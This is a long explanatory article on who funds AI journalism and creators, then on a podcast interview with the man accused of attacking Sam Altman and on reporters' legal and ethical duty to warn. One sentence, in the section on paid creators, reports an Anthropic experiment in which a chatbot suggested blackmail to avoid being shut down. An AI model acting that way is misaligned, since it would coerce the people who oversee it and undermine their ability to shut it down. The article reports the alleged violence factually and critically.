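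The Tarbell Center also has views of its own. In an appeal to donors, it wrote that it wanted AI reporting to be at least as urgent as climate reporting, and it listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI among the reasons newsrooms fall short. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to be adopted slowly, might call that scepticism good judgement. But the new fund's priorities are broader than the appeal suggests. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists lobbying, labour markets, China and AI's potential to transform society alongside scrutiny of the leading companies.

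Tarbell uses two firewalls, rules that separate the people who give money from the people who decide what to publish. One is between its donors and its staff, and the other is between its staff and the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

Newton had ties to Tarbell before the grant. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the judges of Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, and Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell through Platformer without any interference. Roose is in a good position to know, but he also benefits from the grant.

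Firewalls can stop a donor from rewriting an article, but they don't affect whom the donor chooses to fund. Newton and Roose were questioning AI executives about safety years before Tarbell's grant, so it did not create their interest. But the grant can help a show that takes AI risk seriously stay in business while a show that doesn't runs out of money. Listeners would then hear fewer sceptics, even if nobody asked the hosts to change what they said.

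An owner has more power over a publication than a grant-maker does, because an owner can replace the editor. Tarbell publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that its journalists work independently of Tarbell and Coefficient Giving. It also states the publication's core view, that there is a "non-negligible chance" society is close to developing transformative AI, so readers can take that view into account. Any show owned by an AI company or its investors would owe its audience the same openness, including about who can dismiss the host.

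### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the NBC article, was a Tarbell donor. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

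OpenAI was right that readers should have known about this connection from the start, but the connection was slight. Manifund records $150,000 from the institute, about 0.6% of Tarbell's income. OpenAI's complaint was not about the accuracy of the reporting, and Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the work "instead of addressing the factual findings".

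Accelerationists and their allies objected to the whole arrangement, telling Tani that newsrooms were accepting free labour and tilting their coverage towards one ideology. Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to consider such arrangements carefully when trust in the media was so low. His own outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A media ethics specialist he asked for an opinion declined to give one because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

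### Creators paid to warn about AI

Several AI safety groups also pay people who make online videos, who can reach far more viewers than the groups' own channels. According to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn a total of just over 8,000 views, while one episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

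The Future of Life Institute launched a digital media programme in 2025 and has funded 30 projects through it. The programme's application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week scheme in Berkeley, required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. They could cover job losses as well as extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, posted mainly about work.

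The report does not give the fee for any single video or describe how creators told viewers about the money, so readers can't tell whether the 1.8 million people who watched the SciShow episode knew who had paid for it. A label at the start would be much more useful than a line in the description, which many viewers never open.

Although ControlAI sponsored a SciShow episode, Hank Green, the show's best-known presenter, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people. He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI hype. But viewers who saw only the sponsored episode would not have heard those guests.

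Creators, including those who live on advertising, may exaggerate without encouragement from a funder because a more frightening title can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

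### Money from the industry

OpenAI is the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, puts its cash gifts to US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, far more than Microsoft or Google gave. Tofel, who once ran the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, discloses that he occasionally consults for two of the organisations that distribute this money, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute.

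OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million in July 2026, along with $3 million in credits for its technology, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that such partnerships served the company's mission and were not commercial necessities. Tofel sees them as marketing that may also soften support for regulation. The credits fit his account better than the cash does, because a newsroom that builds its tools on OpenAI's models may keep paying for the models after the credits run out.

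OpenAI also funds newsrooms directly. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) reports that the company paid for Axios to open newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and already had ties to 19 publishers and journalism organisations. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training that would begin at two American journalism schools.

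| Who pays | Who receives | Reported amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell | Machine Gods | $480,000 | A twice-weekly show about AI |
| Tarbell | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | Coverage of AI, politics and money |
| Future of Life Institute | Online creators and similar projects | $100,000 a month planned | Content about AI safety |
| OpenAI | US newsrooms, partly through other organisations | $25 million over a few years | Mostly local news and the use of AI in newsrooms |
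| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years | Local news |

The $26 million that Tarbell has received cannot be compared directly with the $25 million that OpenAI has given. Tarbell's total includes money it spends on its own staff and training. OpenAI's figure leaves out several large one-off gifts, so the company's full spending on journalism is considerably higher.

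Safety donors mostly pay journalists to cover AI, which could lead to more stories about its dangers. OpenAI mostly pays for local news and for newsrooms to use AI, and an editor who needs that money may hesitate to investigate the company. Tofel has seen editors stay independent of their funders many times, but he expects this to become harder as the gifts get larger. He also warns that Facebook and Google once funded news generously and then pulled back.

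Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump have also backed super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees call AI safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Tofel writes that OpenAI spent about as much trying to influence one Manhattan congressional primary in spring 2026 as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years. This spending can affect coverage if reporters adopt the committees' label as a neutral description, even though it does not pay them.

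### Partners, books and shares

A reporter's personal ties can matter as much as an outlet's funders. Newton begins his columns about AI with the words "My fiancé works at Anthropic" and a link to a longer statement. In *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, an April 2026 column for Platformer, he accused OpenAI of calling for democratic control of AI while fighting attempts to regulate it. The notice appears above the column, so readers learn of his household's stake in OpenAI's rival before they read the criticism.

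Readers can then ask how much of the argument depends on trusting Newton. Very little does, because he quotes Altman's published warnings and names the bills that OpenAI opposed, which anyone can look up. A column that relied on unnamed sources inside OpenAI would require far more trust.

Transformer has a stricter rule for its own staff. A reporter whose spouse works at an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may cover its competitors with a disclosure. This rule would allow Newton's column on Altman, but probably not his column on the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, even though he disclosed his fiancé's job there too. The drawback is that the public would lose an experienced reporter's work on one of the most important companies in the field.

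Transformer also bars its staff from owning shares in individual companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI. This rule is easy to follow, since a reporter can sell shares or hold a broad index fund. Transformer understandably does not disclose friendships, since nobody could list them all, but friendship may influence a writer more than a few shares would. Tom Chivers's deference to some of the rationalists he met is a mild example.

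Books create another financial interest. Roose has been working on one about the race to AGI, which will probably sell better if the race seems momentous. The first episode of Machine Gods included a segment on an AI-generated imitation that was taking sales from Roose's book on Amazon. The segment was real news, but it also told listeners that he had a book for sale. Nate Soares and Gary Marcus also have books to sell, so a host who mentions one guest's book as a possible motive should mention the other's.

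Reporters' employers have interests as well. Some news publishers are fighting AI companies in court over the use of their articles, which gives them a reason to want those companies to lose. Others have signed deals with the same companies. The Washington Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI in its report on paid creators, in brackets near a passage about an OpenAI executive. Reporters usually have no say in these lawsuits and deals, but readers can't judge whether they affected a story unless somebody mentions them.

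### Advertisements in *The Last Invention*

A podcast may carry some advertisements that its producers arranged and others that software inserted. Longview thanked one sponsor, Ground News, in the notes to the sceptics' episode of February 2026. The notes included a discount offer and a link labelled as a paid sponsorship. Because Longview named the sponsor itself, a listener can reasonably hold the producers responsible for the choice. Ground News sells access to news coverage and has no obvious stake in whether AGI arrives.

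With automatic advertising, producers mark places in an episode where an advertisement could go, and advertisers pay to reach certain kinds of listeners. When someone downloads the episode, the hosting company's software fills those places. Two people who play the same episode may therefore hear different advertisements, and the producers may not have heard either one. Producers can often block categories of advertiser, but they don't usually approve each advertisement.

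The notes to *The Last Invention* end with a standard line from Megaphone, the company that hosts the audio, inviting listeners to learn about their "ad choices". The line appears even on episodes that name no sponsor, including the April 2026 interview with the man accused of trying to kill Altman, so it doesn't prove that any advertisement ran in that episode. Even an AI company's advertisement during the doomers' episode would not show that Longview had sought the company's money. It would be fairer to ask the producers whether they block advertisements from companies they report on.

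Advertisements that hosts read themselves raise a harder problem. Tani notes that podcasts can charge more for them because listeners trust the hosts. The sponsor is buying some of that trust, so disclosing the payment would not be enough if a host read an AI company's advertisement and then interviewed its chief executive. It would be better to turn the sponsor down.

Longview also asks listeners to subscribe, which makes it less dependent on any one company. But subscribers can influence a show too. A producer who loses paying listeners after a sympathetic episode about accelerationists may hesitate to make another.

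### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure works best when it is specific and appears before the reader has formed a view. "Supported by the Tarbell Center" would mean little to most people. Tofel argues that newsrooms that use an AI company's money to build tools should name the company, not just the organisation that passed the money on. Newsrooms should apply the same rule to money from AI safety funders. In its article, NBC could have disclosed from the start that Tarbell paid the reporter, that Coefficient Giving was Tarbell's largest donor, and that an organisation in the article had also given Tarbell money.

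Even a perfect disclosure leaves readers to guess how much to discount what they read. Some will ignore the disclosure, while others will dismiss an accurate article because they dislike the donor. Disclosure also can't reveal an investigation that an editor dropped to avoid upsetting a funder, because there is no article to attach it to. To prevent that, an outlet needs editors who don't depend on any single source of income. Tarbell is in a weak position here because 89% of its money comes from one foundation.

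### Whether the money changes the coverage

Funding affects how much journalists and creators say about AI. The Frame Fellowship set a 60% quota, and NPR's team received its grant specifically to cover AI's links with politics and money. There is little evidence on whether funding also affects what journalists conclude.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who were also writing about deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, and the energy use of data centres. It also found some positive stories, and neither it nor Tani identified an article that a donor had altered.

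Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the Tarbell Center's fundraising page that its fellows often asked better and more critical questions than their senior colleagues. His account is useful because he had dealt with several fellows as a source, but it is not independent evidence, since he was also recommending a $10,000 donation.

A better test would compare a fellow's articles with those of other AI reporters in the same newsroom. Suppose half of the fellow's articles concern AI safety, against a fifth of the others'. The money might explain the gap, but so might the fellow's existing interests or an editor's decision to assign that subject. Researchers could remove differences between people by comparing the same reporter's work before, during and after the fellowship. To look for slant, they could ask readers to rate how fairly each article treats the companies and their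 critics, without telling them who funded the reporter.

The same test should apply to OpenAI's money. Axios published its uncritical article on Altman's dinner with reporters seven months after OpenAI agreed to fund four Axios local newsrooms. The timing alone doesn't show that the funding affected the article's tone, because reporters at many outlets write up an executive's remarks in the same way when they have only a day to do it. To blame the money, a critic would have to show that Axios treats OpenAI more gently than it treats Google or Anthropic, or more gently than it did before January 2025.

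## The interview with the man later charged with attacking Sam Altman

In January 2026, Longview's team interviewed Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 19-year-old from Texas who started to talk of violence. About ten weeks later, police arrested him after attacks on Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. Most of what the public knows about the interview comes from a post by Andy Mills and an episode of *The Last Invention*, both released by Longview. The two accounts differ in ways that affect how dangerous Moreno-Gama seems to have been in January.

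### A question on a Discord server

Mills writes in Longview's post that the team found Moreno-Gama on a Discord server called Stop AI. He used the name "Butlerian Jihad", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and had asked the group whether he would get banned for talking about violence.

One of the Longview reporters asked him in a direct message to elaborate. He replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of fatally shooting the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. Dorgan (2026), in *Altman attack suspect referenced Luigi Mangione as copycat fears grow*, reports that the Wall Street Journal reviewed screenshots of the messages.

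Stop AI gives the same account of the question in a statement that Goldman quotes. The group says Moreno-Gama joined its public forum, introduced himself, asked about violence, got a firm "yes" and stopped posting there. Stop AI dates this to several months before the alleged crimes, while Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, places it "earlier this year". If both are right, he asked in January, weeks before the interview.

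Reporters can easily confuse this forum with PauseAI's Discord server, which he also used, and attribute his posts to the wrong group. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* gives his alias on PauseAI's server as "Butlerian Jihadist". He posted his most quoted line, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", there on 3 December 2025, but the question about violence appeared on this forum.

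PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that he posted 34 messages over about two years. The group says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that moderators found one ambiguous and warned him about it. It does not identify that message, which may or may not be the one about midnight. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Reporters who draw on an open forum should save their own copies of messages early.

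### What he told Mills about AI

Moreno-Gama surprised the team by agreeing to an interview, and Mills spoke to him remotely in late January. In The Last Invention's *Sam Altman’s Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026), Mills calls him "Discord Dan", with his consent. Mills says many people were posting similar things online but very few would give an interview.

The available transcript of the episode is machine-generated and contains errors such as "Kikowski" for Yudkowsky and "PAWS AI" for PauseAI. Its wording is most reliable where Mills quotes the same words in his post.

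Moreno-Gama said he grew up in the suburbs and spent his childhood arguing in YouTube comment sections. He watched clips of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later became a supporter of Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT came out when he was in high school, and at first he thought it was wonderful because it would do his homework. His curiosity about what it was led him to videos of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

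He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but he liked watching debates and decided that opponents rarely answered Yudkowsky's main arguments. He kept raising the subject with people in his life until, by his own account, he became annoying about it. His mother suggested that he join an organisation, and he chose PauseAI in 2024.

Many lawful campaigners would agree with most of what he told Mills about policy. He did not object to chatbots or to AI for scientific research. He wanted regulation and perhaps a cap on new data centres, and he thought the public would vote against building AGI if asked. Mills raised a common accelerationist argument, that nobody held a vote on the printing press or the light bulb. He replied that Gutenberg and Edison had not said their inventions had a one-in-four chance of killing everybody.

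In the published version, Mills does not ask where "one in four" came from. The number matches Dario Amodei's reported 25%, though his estimate was not for extinction alone. It is five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Mills later wrote that Moreno-Gama's view of the risk was in line with what many leading researchers had said. Some researchers do give figures that high or higher, but most give lower ones. If Mills had asked about the number, listeners could have heard how firmly Moreno-Gama held it and whether he knew it was higher than most researchers' estimates.

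### What he said about violence

Mills then disclosed that he was working on a story about political violence. Moreno-Gama was entitled to know this, but it also gave him a reason to be careful. He had already asked one group whether talk of violence would have consequences, and Mills was recording the interview. His answers after this point are better evidence of what he was willing to say in public than of what he believed.

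Moreno-Gama first said that people must exhaust peaceful means, such as protests and sharing information, "before we even think about violence". Mills noticed that this did not rule out violence later and asked whether it was an option. Mills also asked whether people had to prevent extinction "by whatever means necessary" if the industry kept going. After a long pause, Moreno-Gama said, "I'll say no comment."

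His refusal to answer is not an admission, since a nervous 19-year-old might refuse because the question frightened him. But he had talked freely until then, and someone who rejects violence can easily say so. He came closer to an answer elsewhere in the recording, when he said he would normally advocate violence only as a last resort, stumbled into the phrase "final solution" and tried to take it back. The producers put this clip near the start of the episode, after the news of the arrest, so listeners cannot tell what question he was answering.

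Mills next asked about the "Luigi-ing" remark. Moreno-Gama said that people say such things all the time and that he did not mean it as a threat. Mills suggested that he was "essentially being provocative", and he agreed. His agreement is weak evidence of what he meant, because Mills supplied the explanation instead of leaving him to find one. The explanation also fits the circumstances badly. Mills called the remark a post, which could provoke a crowd, but Moreno-Gama had written it privately to one reporter who had asked him to explain himself. He may still have wanted to shock that reporter.

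Finally, Mills asked whether he thought it would be "wise" for someone to kill Sam Altman. Moreno-Gama said no, arguing that executives like Altman have unlimited resources, that one person would not make much difference, and that it was neither practical nor worth it. He added that he understood the frustration of someone who might advocate it. In the published recording, he never says that killing Altman would be wrong.

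Mills's wording may partly explain this, because "wise" invites an answer about whether a killing would work. If Mills had then asked whether it would be wrong, listeners would know whether Moreno-Gama had a moral objection he had not thought to mention.

The difference matters because a practical objection can disappear when circumstances change. Authorities say that in April he was carrying a document in which he wrote that he "must lead by example" if he was going to advocate that others kill. Someone who thinks one attacker achieves little might change his mind if he expects others to follow. But this connection depends on the document police found in April. In January, his answer could equally have come from someone who was losing interest in the idea.

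### The arrest and the episode

Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports the authorities' allegation that Moreno-Gama threw an incendiary device at Altman's home at about four in the morning on 10 April, set an outside gate alight and ran away. Less than an hour later, they say, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

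Longview had not yet broadcast any of the interview. Its feed for *The Last Invention* had carried the sceptics' episode in February, and a repeat of a programme about a computer built from living brain cells on the day before the attack. When the authorities released the suspect's name, Mills realised that the suspect was "Dan".

The episode came out on 16 April and lasts about 20 minutes, including news clips and Mills's narration. Longview linked to the criminal complaint, the prosecutors' press releases and the statements from PauseAI and Altman in the episode notes. Mills asked Moreno-Gama's parents for an interview, but they did not respond.

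Other choices were less careful. The title calls Moreno-Gama "Sam Altman's Attacker", which treats his guilt as settled before a court had decided it. Mills chose a better title, *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, for the longer article he published in The Free Press the same day (Mills, 2026).

The sound editing could also mislead listeners about PauseAI. Just after Moreno-Gama says he joined the group, the episode cuts to protesters chanting "Stop AI" and demanding that OpenAI close. A listener could easily imagine him in that crowd, or think PauseAI had organised it. According to PauseAI, he took part in none of its campaigns or events. The automated summary on the transcript's website seems to make the same mistake, listing PauseAI alongside "Stop AI protests against OpenAI". Mills could have prevented the confusion with one sentence of narration.

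### Differences between the published versions

The question about killing Altman appears twice in the episode. Mills also describes it in his post, so the public has three versions of the answer.

| | The Last Invention, opening minutes | The Last Invention, main interview | Longview's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills's question | Would it be wise to kill Altman? | The same | Should someone kill Altman? |
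| The answer | "No" | "No", followed by several practical reasons | "Um, no", and one person would not make much of a dent |
| Peaceful means first | Left out | Included | Left out |
| His explanation of "Luigi-ing" | Left out | He did not mean it literally | Left out |
| His view of Mangione | Left out | Left out | He disagreed with the act but found it interesting that many people excused it |

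In the opening minutes, Mills tells listeners that the young man seemed to back away from some of what he had written online. They hear the question, the word "No" and then the news of 10 April. This dramatic cut makes the answer sound like a plain rejection of violence that he later betrayed. The rest comes later in the same episode, but anyone who hears only the opening will not know that his objection to violence was practical.

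The post errs in the opposite direction. Mills quotes Moreno-Gama's refusal to comment and moves straight to the question about Altman, leaving out the call to exhaust peaceful means and the claim that "Luigi-ing" was only a provocation. He also writes that Moreno-Gama "believes that the time has come to use violence to stop AGI". Moreno-Gama says nothing that strong in the published interview. In the episode, Mills describes the man he spoke to in January as still unsure how far he and others should go. That description fits the recorded answers much better than the one in the post, which Mills wrote after the arrest.

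The two accounts also differ on when the man said, "Not too many people would do it." In the episode, he says this at the end of his answer about Altman. In the post, Mills says the interview ended with a separate question about whether many others wanted violence against the people building AI, and he presents the remark as the man's reply. The producers may have cut the question and joined the two answers, or Mills may have misremembered the order; the unedited recording would show which. If the producers did join the answers, they made a comment about other people sound like part of the man's own reason for not killing Altman.

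### What Longview knew in January

By the end of January, Longview's team knew that Moreno-Gama had asked about discussing violence, had written privately of "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", and had declined to rule violence out. The team also knew his practical reasons for not killing Altman and his remark about Mangione. Mills admits that the Mangione remark stands out to him now in a way it did not at the time.

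In the published material, Moreno-Gama gives no date, place, weapon or plan. He also names no target, and it was Mills who brought up Altman. Longview may have known more than it has published. Neither account makes clear whether the team had Moreno-Gama's full name in January. Mills recognised him when the authorities released his name, which suggests that Mills already knew it, but he may have recognised a photograph or worked out who it was from other details.

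Other evidence existed in January, but the team may not have seen it. For example, anyone who joined PauseAI's server could have read the message about midnight, and the reporters might have found it by searching for his alias on related forums. They would have learned from it that he was growing impatient, but not that he was planning an attack.

The more alarming facts came out only after the arrest, including the journey from Texas and the document, which the authorities say listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. At a bail hearing in May, the prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, said that he had planned "for weeks". The attack came about ten weeks after the interview, so even if Trevisan is right, he may have had no plan when he spoke to Mills.

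Mills does not mention in the post or the episode any warning to the police, OpenAI or Altman. He also does not say that the team considered one and decided against it, or whether anyone at Longview contacted Moreno-Gama again between January and April. Longview may have warned someone and kept quiet about it for legal reasons while a prosecution was under way. Until Mills or Longview says whether it did, other journalists should not write that the team told no one.

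### The case in court

Moreno-Gama, now 20, faces state and federal charges. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, and carry between 19 years and life in prison. The two federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damage or attempted damage with explosives, which carries up to 20.

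The number of charges varies between reports. Mills wrote in April of 13 felony counts. In May, Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* listed eight state charges, which makes ten with the federal ones. Prosecutors may have changed the charges, or Mills and Courthouse News may have counted differently, so a reporter who gives a total should also give its date and source.

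The lawyers disagree about what kind of crime this was. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that the public defender, Diamond Ward, called it "a property crime at best" after the first court appearance on 14 April. Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed intent to murder and that the victim's wealth made no difference. Associated Press (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson.

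Judge Kenneth Wine refused bail later that month. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. Wine cited the violence and the long preparation.

In June, news emerged that police were also looking into whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. If she did help him, PauseAI and others were wrong to assume that he acted entirely alone. But the call is weak evidence that she did, since someone who knew nothing of any plan could have made it.

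ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) describes a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of being prosecuted. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. The judge set 19 August for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. It is unclear whether that hearing went ahead or what the judge decided. Moreno-Gama remains accused, with no known verdict.

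### "Earnest" and "cogent", or seriously ill

Mills wrote that Moreno-Gama had seemed "an earnest, cogent 19-year-old". The defence says that at the time of the alleged attack he was in acute psychosis, a state in which a person loses touch with reality. According to Ward, Moreno-Gama started seeing a psychiatrist in February and has more than one diagnosis. His parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

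Both accounts could be accurate. Mills spoke to him in late January, and a person's mental health can deteriorate badly in ten weeks. Someone who is already ill can also hold a sensible conversation about a subject he has studied for years. The man's beliefs about AI don't show whether he was ill, because plenty of healthy people think AGI could kill everyone.

Each account has its limits. Mills is not a clinician and met Moreno-Gama remotely, as a journalist who wanted a good interview. Ward is defending Moreno-Gama, and an account of sudden illness may help answer the charge that he planned a murder. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward replied that prosecutors were not entitled to more until 30 days before the trial. The public cannot properly test the claim of psychosis until a court hears the medical evidence.

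Listeners can't reliably judge Moreno-Gama's mental state in January from the episode, although Mills invites them to make up their own minds. Producers usually cut hesitations, repetitions and digressions to make an interview easier to follow, and these might help show whether a speaker was thinking clearly. A psychiatrist would need the full recording and would still want to examine Moreno-Gama in person.

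## When a reporter should warn someone

A duty to warn is a legal or moral obligation to alert a possible victim or the authorities to a threat. Longview has not said whether its team warned anyone about Daniel Moreno-Gama in the roughly ten weeks between the interview and his arrest. Based on the published facts, US federal law did not require a warning. The moral question is harder, because a reporter who hears violent talk has to guess what the speaker will do, and most people who talk about violence never attack anyone.

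### What American law requires

US federal law contains no general duty to report a planned crime. The closest offence is misprision of felony. Justia's *Misprision of felony* (2020) gives the text of the statute, which applies to someone who knows of the "actual commission" of a federal felony, conceals it and does not report it as soon as possible. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The statute does not cover an attack that a source only talks about, because the attack has not happened yet.

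Even after a crime, silence alone is not enough to convict someone of misprision, the federal offense of concealing a felony. Federal judges in California and other western states can use the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *24.1 Misprision of Felony (18 U.S.C. § 4)* (2026). Under it, prosecutors must prove that a federal felony took place and that the defendant knew about it, knew it was a federal felony, failed to notify a federal authority, and did something to hide the crime. According to the instruction, "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." A reporter who learns that a source firebombed an office last year and keeps quiet has therefore not committed misprision, but might have if they also deleted the source's messages to keep them from the police.

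A plan can include a crime that has already happened, though. One federal charge against Moreno-Gama is possession of an unregistered firearm, which a person can commit long before any attack. If a source holds an illegal weapon up to the camera, the reporter has seen evidence of a crime and needs to consult a lawyer before promising to keep it secret.

States have their own laws, some of which resemble the federal one. *Misprision of Crimes*, by the legal scholar Kaufman, describes a state law that makes it illegal to know of a serious crime and "conceal and not disclose it". The penalty is a fine of up to $300 and up to a year in prison. This law also applies only after someone has committed the crime. Other states' laws may go further, so a reporter should check the law where they live and where the source lives.

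Therapists are the best-known exception to the rule that people need not warn of someone else's violence. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Reporters do not treat the people they interview and have no training in judging who is dangerous, so the court's reasoning does not easily extend to them.

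Many states also have shield laws, which let reporters refuse to name a source in court and, in some states, refuse to hand over unpublished material. These laws do not stop a reporter from warning a victim, so they do not justify staying silent. A promise to the source is a more serious obstacle, but the reporter controls what that promise covers.

### The British duty to report terrorism

British law goes much further when the crime is terrorism. Section 38B of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, which Parliament added in 2001, requires anyone with information that they know or believe might materially help prevent an act of terrorism to tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. Failing to do so can lead to up to ten years in prison. The duty also covers information that would help the police catch or convict a terrorist. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse, but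 the section doesn't exempt any profession.

This offence, unlike misprision, covers attacks that have not happened, and a person can commit it just by staying silent. The Act's definition of terrorism includes serious violence meant to intimidate part of the public for a political or ideological cause. A plan to kill AI executives in order to frighten the industry into stopping could well fit that definition. A British reporter who received a private message about "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs" would have needed a lawyer that day. The offence depends on what the reporter knew or believed, so a reporter who sincerely took the message for a joke would have a defence if a jury believed them.

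The British broadcaster Channel 4 forbids programme-makers to interview known or suspected terrorists before taking legal advice, according to its *Terrorism* guidance. A reporter should read the statute as well as a handbook, because the guidance gives the maximum sentence as five years, although an amendment in April 2019 set it at ten.

British courts give weight to protecting sources. In March 2022 a judge in London let Chris Mullin, a journalist and former government minister, keep an alleged IRA terrorist's identity secret, even though the police had sought it under the Terrorism Act. But that case was about a bombing in the 1970s, and a judge might have less sympathy for a reporter who kept quiet about an attack the police could still have stopped.

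### What the journalism codes cover

American journalists commonly turn to the code of the Society of Professional Journalists. The version in force at the time of the January interview, *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), contains 35 principles, none of which concerns a source who talks of violence. A reporter who stays silent could cite the line that journalists should "keep the promises they make", while one who gives a warning could cite the duty to treat members of the public, as well as sources, as "human beings deserving of respect".

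The society also asks journalists to minimise harm, but the code's examples are of harm that reporting causes, such as intruding on grief or prejudicing a trial, rather than murder by a source. The line asking journalists to "explain ethical choices and processes to audiences" is more useful for Longview. If a lawyer had told Mills not to discuss whether the team considered a warning, Mills could have told the audience that.

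Members of the society approved a new version of the code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) lists the subjects of the changes, including machine-generated content, fairness in reporting allegations and the treatment of hateful or harmful material. The list does not mention threats by sources. The code is voluntary. Chris Vaccaro, then the society's president, told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) that it could apply to "everybody creating content". That would include podcasters, who often have no newsroom lawyer to ask when the code doesn't cover a situation.

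Channel 4's *Filming with criminals* is more specific. The broadcaster tells its programme-makers that they have no general legal duty to report crimes that contributors disclose, but that it may decide they have an ethical duty, depending on the facts. They must consult their commissioning editor and a lawyer early on. This makes clear who decides, which helps when a reporter is tired, excited about a recording and fond of the source. However, Channel 4 does not list the facts that would create an ethical duty, so the guidance leaves open how to decide.

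Channel 4 also tells crews filming criminal activity "to observe not participate". In context, this is about not helping or provoking a crime, for example by lending a criminal a phone or giving one a lift. Calling the police does neither, so the instruction is not a reason for a reporter to stay out of a source's plans altogether.

### How people who attack differ from people who talk

Specialists in threat assessment, who try to work out whether a particular person will commit violence, call it "leakage" when someone tells a third party that they intend to harm a target. They count telling the target directly as a threat instead. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* describes a broader term, "leaking", which includes fantasies, approval of earlier attacks and a strong interest in them. The remark about "Luigi-ing" would be leakage if Moreno-Gama was stating an intention, but leaking in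 the broader sense if he meant only that he sympathised with Luigi Mangione's admirers.

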